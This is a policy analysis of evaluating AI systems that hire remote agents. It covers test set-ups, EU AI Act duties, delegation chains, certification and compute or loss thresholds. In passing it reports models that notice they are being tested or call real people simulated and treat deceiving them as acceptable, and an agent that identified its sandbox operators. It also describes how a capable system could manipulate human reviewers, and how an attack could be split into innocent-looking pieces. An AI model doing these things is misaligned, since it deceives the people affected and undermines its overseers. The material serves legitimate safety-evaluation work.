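A simulation avoids this problem by having a language model play the vendor. However, a simulated chemist can't supply chemistry knowledge that the model playing it lacks, or a real vendor's private data. If the evaluator gives the simulated vendor the right answers, the score mostly reflects that decision. Simulations are better for studying conduct, such as whether a model gives a vendor confidential information or pays for bad work. AISI used its 100 scenarios this way, to measure what models would try to do rather than what they could achieve.

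In a closed pool, such as DecisionBench's eleven models, the helpers actually carry out the tasks they are given. The evaluator can log both sides of each exchange and keep the helpers offline so that they can't look up answers. The evaluator can also include a model without safeguards and give it harmful tasks that would be irresponsible to send to a stranger.

Filling the pool is harder, because an evaluator that has to run every helper on its own servers will mostly be limited to open-weight models unless developers provide others. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A pool of open models would therefore probably understate what the best vendors can add, but only by months of progress.

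With filtered live access, the model can reach real vendors only through a gateway that enforces an approved list and a spending limit. This is the only one of the four set-ups that shows how vendors price their work, which jobs they refuse and how much their quality varies. But an approved list gives little protection when the danger is in the messages the model sends. Much of the AISI incident took place on GitHub, a site that programmers use every day, and a list of reputable sites would probably have included it. Someone would have to check each message before it is sent, which makes the test slower and more expensive.

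Live results also go out of date. Suppose a model scores 62 in January and its successor scores 70 in June. The evaluator can rerun the January model in June to see whether the market has improved. If it now scores 67, the market accounts for 5 of the 8 points and the new model for 3.

The closed pool is the best main measure for a test meant to bound danger, because it lets evaluators use realistic harmful tasks without involving outsiders. A small live test with harmless tasks could show whether real vendors add much more than the pool does. Product comparisons can rely more on live tests, since their tasks are usually safe to send to a vendor.

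### Insulated agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose an arrangement between a closed pool and live access. Agents would trade inside a market separated from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing the web, and a person would approve outputs such as payments or messages before they took effect outside the market. The design is meant to contain dangerous abilities that might emerge from a group of agents in everyday use, but evaluators could use it too.

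Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner. It would have to deposit money before taking on high-stakes work, and would lose the deposit if an independent check found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity spiked.

Completely insulating the market would offer strong protection but limit economic realism, so Tomašev and colleagues prefer a permeable version in which operators define, monitor and control every channel. The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but any channel that allows this could also let something harmful out, which they call the leakage problem. Human approval may not be enough to prevent this, because a highly capable system could manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests.

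To test hiring, an evaluator could invite vendors to offer their agents in a market for a few weeks, freeze the agents' versions, and give every tested model the same budget. The score would then reflect specialist tools and private data that a pool of general-purpose models lacks. *Diagon*'s simulated market was a small step in this direction, but it had no outside vendors.

The design would still miss some agents that matter most for misuse. A seller whose agent has no safeguards is unlikely to register a legal owner and submit to checks, so the evaluator would have to add an equivalent agent itself. Ordinary vendors might also want a lot of money before letting an outside body monitor their systems. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with prototypes for narrow, easily controlled uses, which seems sensible because much of the proposal is untested.

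### When a model suspects a simulation

A model's inferences about a test can distort the results in either direction. It may treat people worse if it infers that they are simulated, or behave better than usual if it infers that someone is testing its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues report that in AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent and the other six models in less than 10 percent. Separately, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified this as at least part of the test's purpose 45 percent of the time.

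A model is probably most likely to suspect a test when services are simulated, because software that makes up a whole website can contradict itself. A closed pool gives the model less reason for suspicion, since real models do the work, but it may still recognize the laboratory. In April 2026, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and identified one of its operators, despite countermeasures. In a fully offline test, the model has no outsiders to mistreat, but suspicion could still affect how hard it tries.

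Live access doesn't remove the problem either. Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet when it called real people simulated. Hiring could make this mistake more common, because Mythos 5 took signs of AI use as evidence that a person was simulated, and every vendor on an agent market is an AI. A model that reasons this way could dismiss all the vendors as part of the test and treat deceiving them as acceptable, although real companies run them and would bear the losses.

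Nobody seems to have measured how such suspicions affect hiring itself. A model might spend too freely if it thinks its budget isn't real, or ignore good work if it thinks its helpers are fake. An evaluator could test this by giving a model the same harmless tasks in a closed pool and with live access, and comparing how often it hires, what it pays and how carefully it checks the results. Some differences would come from the vendors, so the two pools should use the same underlying models where possible.

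Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has stated that its surroundings are simulated. The rule is sound for hiring tests too, since some models also make this claim in ordinary use, when the vendors and the money are real.

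## Who has to evaluate the hired agents

A system's score when it can hire agents depends partly on agents that its developer didn't build, and someone has to find out what those agents can do. The most detailed official rules relevant to this are in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in the safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on these developers because their models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing or if the European Commission designates it.

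The code came out in July 2025 and is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act, and other developers have to show this another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list.

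### What the code requires

A developer that follows the code first identifies the risks its model poses. Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" and, in a separate entry, interactions with other AI systems. A remote agent fits both. The list therefore requires the developer to consider that its model might hire agents when it works out how the model could cause harm, but it doesn't require anyone to run a test.

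The duty to test comes from Appendix 3.2, which sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Evaluators must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could. They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools. The developer works out the expected use from the integrations it plans or is considering, and from those it knows people already use with similar models, unless it can rule out the same use of its own model.

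If a developer sells a model with a built-in search of an agent directory, that search is a planned integration, so a test without hiring wouldn't match the expected use. If customers add the search themselves, whether the developer has to test with hiring depends on what it knows. For instance, OKX's marketplace can connect to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The press has reported this, so Anthropic could hardly claim not to know, and on a plain reading it should allow for hiring when it tests its next model.

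A developer that did not know of such a connection would have no duty under this part of the appendix. That could reward ignorance, but the code also directs developers to gather information about each risk and suggests market analyses of what other models can do. A developer that avoided looking at agent markets would have trouble defending that choice.

### Where the wording runs out

The code doesn't specify which agents the model should be able to hire, on what date, or with what budget. "Equivalent tool access" is easy to apply to a calculator, because calculators are much alike. But nearly all the ability a directory adds comes from the agents it lists, so a developer could connect its model to three weak agents and argue that it had matched the expected tools.

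The standard about attackers makes that argument harder to sustain, since an attacker would hire the best agents they could afford. Samwald and colleagues don't set a budget for this attacker, but they do set one for the outside group that a developer must expect to try to steal its model. This group has roughly the skills of ten experienced professionals, several months, and up to €1 million. A developer could use that figure as the upper limit for a hiring test, and could then at least explain its choice easily.

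The code also requires tests to be realistic and reproducible, and a hiring test can't fully be both. But the code lets a developer support its claim of realism by documenting how the test differs from the real world, so a closed pool of agents with an honest list of what it leaves out would probably be acceptable.

Another difficulty is that the market can change while the model stays the same. Developers must update their report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when a model's affordances change materially. The code's example is access to additional tools. If a much stronger agent joins a directory, every model that can search the directory gains an affordance, even though its developer has done nothing. Read literally, the rule could require an update, but only within a reasonable time after the developer learns of the change.

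Another clause offers a more practical route. It requires the developer to describe foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. The developer could name a condition such as "an agent on a public market solves more than half of our hardest cyber tasks" and check for it every month. If the condition came true, the developer would have to update its report.

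The largest gap is that the chapter applies to models but not to AI systems, and a remote agent is a system. The developer of the hiring model may therefore have to count a hired agent's abilities, while the code places no duty on the company that runs that agent.

### Guidance and enforcement since 2025

Later guidance hasn't filled these gaps. In the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, officials confirm that the act covers agents and cite both appendices as relevant to agentic use. They add that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. So a fairly small model could, in principle, come under the stricter rules partly because it is good at using other agents. But the officials call their views on agents "only preliminary" and don't discuss hiring from a directory.

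More may follow, as the AI Office has invited bids for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents. In November 2026, the act's advisory forum discussed agents as a possible topic for its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers responsibilities inside one company, such as who oversees risk and who manages it, but not how to divide them between a developer and the companies whose agents its model hires.

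The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. None of these steps has settled how to count a hired agent.

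For now, each developer chooses its own pool and budget. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects to this kind of discretion in general. She argues that developers make important decisions about what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes the result for biological risk, where differences in methods, baselines and reporting make developers' evaluations hard to compare. Hiring tests would probably have the same problem.

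The AI Office also has limited means to check what developers tell it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Requiring developers to publish the pool, the budget and the date would take them little effort and let a small team compare their results.

### The rule on safe reference models

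Under the code, a developer can skip the outside evaluation and some of the regular reporting if it shows that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" that has already been assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, create no materially different route to harm, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

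- It was on the market before the code came out, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report.
- The developer has enough visibility into its design, abilities, tendencies, affordances and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The code assumes that a developer has visibility into its own models. It assumes visibility into another company's model only if the developer has all the information it would need to carry out a full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.

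A developer might want to use this shortcut for hiring, arguing that its model and a hired agent together are no more dangerous than the hired agent alone. That may well be correct, but the developer would have to use the hired agent's model as the reference, and it usually doesn't know which model that is or when the operator replaces it.

If the operator discloses which open-weight model it uses, the developer can download the parameters, but it still may not know how the model was trained or whether the operator has modified it. It also can't see the operator's instructions, private data or filters. So the shortcut is rarely available for a stranger's agent. A developer can still use marginal reasoning when it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it then has to justify those criteria and carry out the full assessment.

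The rule also affects comparisons between a developer's own models. Suppose a new model has the same solo scores as its predecessor but, unlike its predecessor, can search an agent directory. Access to hired agents is a difference in affordances, so the developer can't use the shortcut if it can foresee that this access would materially increase the risk.

### Six parties that could do the testing

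At least six parties could evaluate a hired agent, and each can see and test different things. Here, "deployer" means the company or person that puts the hiring agent to work.

| Party | What it can see | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the hiring model | Its own model, and the messages to and from hired agents if it hosts the service | Its model with a pool it has chosen |
| Deployer | The purpose of the whole job, the bill and the results | A few candidates, with small trial jobs |
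| Operator of the remote agent | The agent's instructions, tools, data and logs | The complete agent as customers use it |
| Developer of the model beneath the remote agent | The model, and its use if the developer hosts it | The model, including versions with fewer safeguards |
| Directory or marketplace | Agent cards, and ratings and payments if it handles them | Every listed agent, with the same short tests |
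| Outside evaluator | Whatever the others disclose | Any agent it can buy, within the seller's terms |

#### The hiring model's developer

The hiring model's developer has the clearest legal duty, but it can't test the whole market. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. At that rate, one team would need about a thousand years to test the roughly 12,000 reachable agents on the ERC-8004 register. The developer can realistically test its model with a small pool of agents that stands in for the market. It is also best placed to test the model and agents together, because it can give its model the strongest elicitation and knows which safeguards will be in place at release.

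#### The deployer

Only the deployer knows the purpose of the whole job. A bank that asks an agent to review its software can check whether the hired specialists make sense for that purpose. It can also set spending limits and forbid certain kinds of hire. But most deployers lack both the skills and the money to test for dangerous capabilities, and a malicious deployer does not want to.

The AI Act's strictest rules for deployers apply to high-risk systems, such as some of those used in law enforcement or border control. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, monitor it, keep its logs and have competent people oversee it. These duties begin in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others. The act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, so it is unclear whether a company that hires a remote agent for two minutes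 becomes that agent's deployer.

#### The remote agent's operator

The operator can test its agent most cheaply, since one evaluation can serve every customer. The operator can also see the private data and special tools that a closed pool of general-purpose models leaves out. However, it sees only the part of the job it receives, so it can't judge what a client's other hires might add. It also has a commercial reason to describe its agent favorably.

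The EU AI Act imposes few requirements on many operators. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the act imposes none on systems outside its listed risk groups. Officials preparing the law estimated that these would make up 85 percent of all systems. An agent that finds software flaws for other agents could easily be one of them. Even the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't apply to an agent that deals only with other machines, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*.

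Article 25 of the act comes closer to the hiring problem. If a provider builds someone else's AI system or service into a high-risk system, the provider and that supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This suits a hospital supplier that negotiates with a vendor for months, but not an agent that picks a vendor from a directory in seconds. A marketplace could, however, offer a standard agreement that every vendor signs in advance.

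#### The developer of the model beneath

If the remote agent uses a systemic-risk model, that model's developer has the same duties as the hiring model's developer. The remote model's developer should test it in the kinds of agents that people are likely to build with it. The developer can also test versions with fewer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't buy. But it may know nothing about the operator's private data and tools, and it can't see how people use an open-weight model after they download it.

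Two careful developers could therefore each test their own model and both miss what the models can do together. The code encourages developers to cooperate with companies that build on their models and to share evaluation methods, but it doesn't require joint tests of models that might hire one another. The largest developers could run joint tests without a new rule by supplying models to each other's closed pools.

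#### The directory

A directory could give every agent the same short test before listing it and repeat the test at random times. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that even small trial jobs would help buyers. The directory could also ask operators to name the model each agent uses. If most agents used one of a dozen models, evaluators could concentrate on those.

The AI Act has no separate duties for agent directories. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to collect identity details from traders who sell to consumers, but a directory could collect such details without learning what an agent can do. If a directory tested agents strictly, operators could move to one with easier rules, and agents without safeguards would probably not be listed at all.

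#### An outside evaluator

The code requires most developers of systemic-risk models to bring in independent evaluators with expertise in both the risk and model testing. If a developer can't find any after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it can proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators receive access to the model, but the code gives them no right to inspect the agents that the model hires.

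Evaluators can buy an agent's services like any other customer. The code forbids a signatory to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test a released model for it in good faith. An operator outside the code has made no such promise, and its terms may forbid the probing an evaluator wants to do. A marketplace could fix this by requiring operators to allow safety tests as a condition of listing.

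Supervision within the EU is also split. For the rules on transparency and prohibited practices, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office could therefore be responsible for a hiring model while a national authority was responsible for the small company whose agent the model hired, and neither would automatically see both sides of the transaction.

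### When the hired agent hires others

A remote agent can pass part of its job to another remote agent, which can do the same. If each agent hires three others, three levels of hiring bring in 39 agents, and the first agent may have chosen only three of them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a way to keep track of such chains. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C. A has no contract with C and may not know C exists, because B may keep its supplier secret. B therefore checks C's work and sends A a signed report on how well C did and what resources it used. A checks B's work and confirms that B has checked C's. To trust these reports, A needs evidence that B is good at checking, which could come from a third party that certifies B's monitoring.

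Such reports become less reliable as the chain gets longer. If each report is accurate 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of four reports will be entirely accurate only 81 percent of the time. Errors may also be related. If B and C use the same underlying model, B may overlook the mistakes that C tends to make.

Tomašev and colleagues assign liability the same way they assign checking. If C's mistake harms A, A claims against B under their contract. B can't avoid the claim by blaming C, but it can claim against C. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for new authority.

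This is close to how building contractors work, and it gives B a good reason to choose C carefully. But compensation is only useful if someone can pay it, and a vendor that charges a few cents a job can't credibly insure its customer against a serious cyberattack. Liability also takes effect after the harm. Knowing that B is contractually responsible for C doesn't help an evaluator determine what B and C can do together.

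A complete set of signed reports would also not reveal a harmful plan. Someone could divide an attack into pieces that each look innocent, and every agent could do its piece well and honestly report success. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this problem and warn that agents in a long chain may pass requests along without considering them. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or refer them to a person, though too many interruptions could lead people to approve everything.

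The existing standards don't support most of this. Shortly before A2A's first stable release, Tomašev and colleagues noted that the protocol had no standard place for a chain of signatures or a proof that the work was done properly, and no built-in way to negotiate liability. They suggest adding a field where the buyer specifies, before work begins, what evidence it wants, such as a signed test log, so that vendors who can't provide it decline the job. The whole framework is a proposal that they didn't test with real agents.

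An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by using a closed pool of agents, where it can forbid further hiring or record every level of it. In a live test, it can ask vendors not to subcontract, but it would have trouble detecting any that did. It should therefore attribute a vendor's result to the vendor and anyone the vendor hired, not to the vendor's model.

The code's rules on serious incidents also apply to chains. A developer must report an incident if its model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it must report within five days of learning of that involvement. The developers of the models behind A, B and C could therefore all have to report the same attack. But the developer of C's model may never learn that C's small task was part of the attack unless the agents keep a shared record of who hired whom.

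### What a buyer can check today

An agent card is usually the first thing a buyer sees, but even a signed card is weak evidence because the vendor writes it. In DecisionBench, public claims about well-known models didn't help orchestrators pick the best helper, and claims about an unknown vendor's agent are unlikely to be more useful.

Reputation is somewhat better because it reflects completed work. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A dishonest operator could also create fake customers to praise its agent, or hire a competitor's agent and report false failures. Even honest ratings may be inaccurate, since *Diagon*'s buyers had trouble judging work of middling quality.

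Certificates could solve part of this if they covered specific skills. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent carry a portfolio of signed credentials, such as one from a respected body certifying that it can translate legal documents. A buyer could then search for agents with the right credential. Such credentials would be more informative than a single score if the buyer trusts the issuer and the issuer tests the agent on hard enough tasks.

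Existing certificates often cover the organization that runs an agent rather than the agent itself. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems. Certification is a good sign, since a certified operator should have assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing risks. But two operators could hold the same certificate while one runs a harmless scheduling assistant and the other an expert hacking agent.

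A certificate for an agent can also become outdated, because an operator who replaces the model in March is running a different agent from the one tested in January. Retesting after every change would be expensive. One option is a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can prove to a customer which program it is running. The certifier could then tie the certificate to one version of the program, and the customer's software could check that the version hadn't changed. This wouldn't help if the program calls an outside model, which could change while the program stayed the same.

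Buyers and safety evaluators also want different things from a certificate. A buyer wants to know that an agent can do the job. An evaluator trying to estimate the greatest danger an agent could pose wants to know the most it can do and which requests it refuses. A certificate showing that an agent is excellent at finding software flaws would reassure the buyer but worry the evaluator. A useful certificate would therefore report both skills and refusals, and ideally only evaluators would see the most sensitive results.

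### How auditors treat subcontractors

Accountants have faced a similar problem for years. Companies that handle other companies' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls, such as limits on who can open customer files and systems for detecting intruders. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The accountant gives an opinion rather than a pass or fail grade, although many companies advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

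Most of these companies rely on subcontractors. A payroll firm, for example, may keep its customers' records on Amazon's cloud. The firm's own controls can be excellent, but the records are still at risk if Amazon's data centers are not secure. The auditor can treat Amazon in one of two ways.

Under the inclusive method, a single report describes the firm's controls and the subcontractor's relevant controls, and the auditor tests both. The subcontractor has to give the auditor access and make its own written statement about its controls.

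Under the carve-out method, the report identifies the subcontractor's service, but the auditor doesn't test the subcontractor's controls. The report lists the controls that the firm assumes the subcontractor has, such as locks and guards at the data center. The auditor still tests how the firm monitors the subcontractor. To check these assumptions, readers can ask for the subcontractor's own SOC 2 report. This method is much more common, partly because a large cloud company can't open its buildings to every customer's auditor.

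Both methods have a close equivalent in capability evaluation. A test with a closed pool is inclusive, since the evaluator examines the hiring model and the hired agents together. The equivalent of a carve-out would be a solo test with three additions:

- a description of the kinds of work the model can hire others to do
- a list of assumptions about the hired agents, such as "no agent on the market will write working malware on request"
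- a test of how well the model checks the agents it hires

The list of assumptions would improve on current practice, because a solo score already depends on assumptions about the market that usually nobody writes down. Once they are in the report, another evaluator can test them by trying to buy the malware. The developer can also use them as the conditions under which it must update its report to the AI Office.

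The comparison is inexact in a few ways. A payroll firm chooses its cloud provider in advance and keeps it for years, while an agent might choose a new vendor for every task. A carve-out also depends on the subcontractor having a report of its own, and a small vendor in an agent directory may not have one. If the vendor does have a SOC 2 report, it mostly covers whether the vendor protects customers' data. That is useful to a company sending the vendor confidential files, but it is little help in judging whether the agent could assist with an attack.

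An auditor can examine the controls at the payroll firm and Amazon separately and combine the results, because the records should be reasonably safe if both companies protect them properly and each does what the other assumes. But testing agents separately can miss dangerous capabilities that they have only in combination. One agent might be able to find a software flaw but not exploit it, while another can exploit flaws but not find them. Each could pass its own test, and together they could carry out the attack. An evaluator who uses the carve-out method would therefore still have to run some tests in which the model can hire other agents.

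## Whether thresholds for frontier models keep their meaning

Thresholds let regulators and developers sort models in advance, so that only the most dangerous ones need the strictest treatment. This works best when a model's danger depends on the model itself. A model that can hire remote agents gets part of its ability from them, and how much that weakens a threshold depends on what the threshold measures.

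### The legal limits on training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU amended the act in May 2026 and postponed some rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission hasn't yet requested a technical standard for these models, so the code of practice remains the main guide to complying.

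California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and includes the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance worldwide.

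Congress has not passed a comprehensive law of its own. All three state laws let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Congress could also override the state laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal to do so.

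A developer whose model crosses either limit can still release it, but must assess, report and reduce risks. The developer of a dangerous system that stays below the limit could avoid those duties.

### A small model that hires a large one

Qwen3-8B, the small model that NVIDIA's team trained to direct others, is far below both limits. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Running the text through the model takes two of these, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. So:

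training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, that makes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the EU's threshold and less than a fiftieth of California's. NVIDIA's extra training would have needed almost five times as much computing as Alibaba's to bring the total to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

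The table applies the same formula to three other open-weight models, using their developers' figures. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so only those count.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
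| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The trained orchestrator slightly outscored GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by calling GPT-5 and other helpers. A regulator who looked only at the orchestrator's training compute would miss a system that performs like a frontier model.

However, the limit can still apply to the hired model. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, but if it is above 10²⁵, OpenAI has to assess and reduce the model's risks whoever sends the requests. OpenAI also controls the servers that handle those requests, so it can refuse them or close the account. The limit misses only what the orchestrator adds, which here was about two points and a much lower cost.

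If legislators tried to close that gap by adding up the training compute of every model an agent can call, a recipe app that calls GPT-5 would count as a frontier model. The threshold would then no longer separate the few developers who need close supervision from everyone else.

### When the hired agent runs a free model

The problem is harder when the remote agent runs an open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's limit, so a developer that released such a model today would have to give the EU a risk assessment. But once people have downloaded the model, its developer can't see their requests or cut them off. Someone could remove its safeguards and sell the result as a remote agent.

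That seller would probably not take over the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

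The other three models in the table are below both limits. If Qwen3-8B hires an agent that runs Qwen3-235B, neither model exceeds either limit, so nobody has the extra duties unless the Commission designates one of the models. This gap mattered little in 2025, because Qwen3-235B was far weaker than GPT-5 and small models would not have gained much by hiring it for hard questions. It matters more as developers learn to train better models with the same amount of compute.

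### Problems that don't depend on hiring

Compute thresholds would have this problem even if agents never hired other agents. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, although he still considers compute very important for research.

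In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post about the disclosure, backslashN (2026) writes that Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. backslashN argues that this is bad news for international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters, because smaller clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's very largest models having used more.

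The Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who warns, based on these figures, that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss fairly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

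The drafters' statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* raises the opposite concern, that the EU threshold will cover too many models. It says the rules were written for about 5 to 15 developers, and cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, most of which won't be among the most advanced. It asks the Commission to consider raising the threshold, making it easier for developers to contest, or adding criteria based on capability.

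A compute threshold can cover many ordinary models and still miss some dangerous ones. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, while better algorithms let the leading developers reach the frontier with fewer.

How quickly a limit goes out of date depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, and estimates differ widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

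*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports on small models trained with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or a little less than twofold a year. At that rate, the same drop would take more than three and a half years. But the study used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU's limit, and covered only the first stage of training. Its figure is therefore probably too low for leading developers, who have private methods and also improve later stages.

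Hiring weakens thresholds further, mainly because a developer needs to train and release only one strong model below the limit for every weaker agent to be able to use it without any training.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

One alternative is to limit how good a model is after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. Evaluators calculate it by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in a sample of text it hasn't seen. A related measure, perplexity, is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a 1 in 4 chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

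In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published this measure for 13 of the company's models. He proposed that developers agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

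Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. A METR employee makes this point in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but is unsure whether loss is the right measure for slowing AI down.

Kaplan supports sharing the figures but thinks loss alone makes a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers behind this argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

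| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. These comparisons are rough because the capability scores come from tests with different settings (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). But the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is probably too large for the settings to explain.

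Loss is even less informative about what a model can do by hiring other models. When Qwen3-8B gained access to a pool of other models, its HLE score rose sharply, but its loss stayed the same because its parameters had not changed.

A loss limit could still slow improvement in the best agents that anyone could hire if all the leading developers kept to it, because every remote agent runs on some model. A limit on a single orchestrator wouldn't do this.

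Developers could also get around a loss limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

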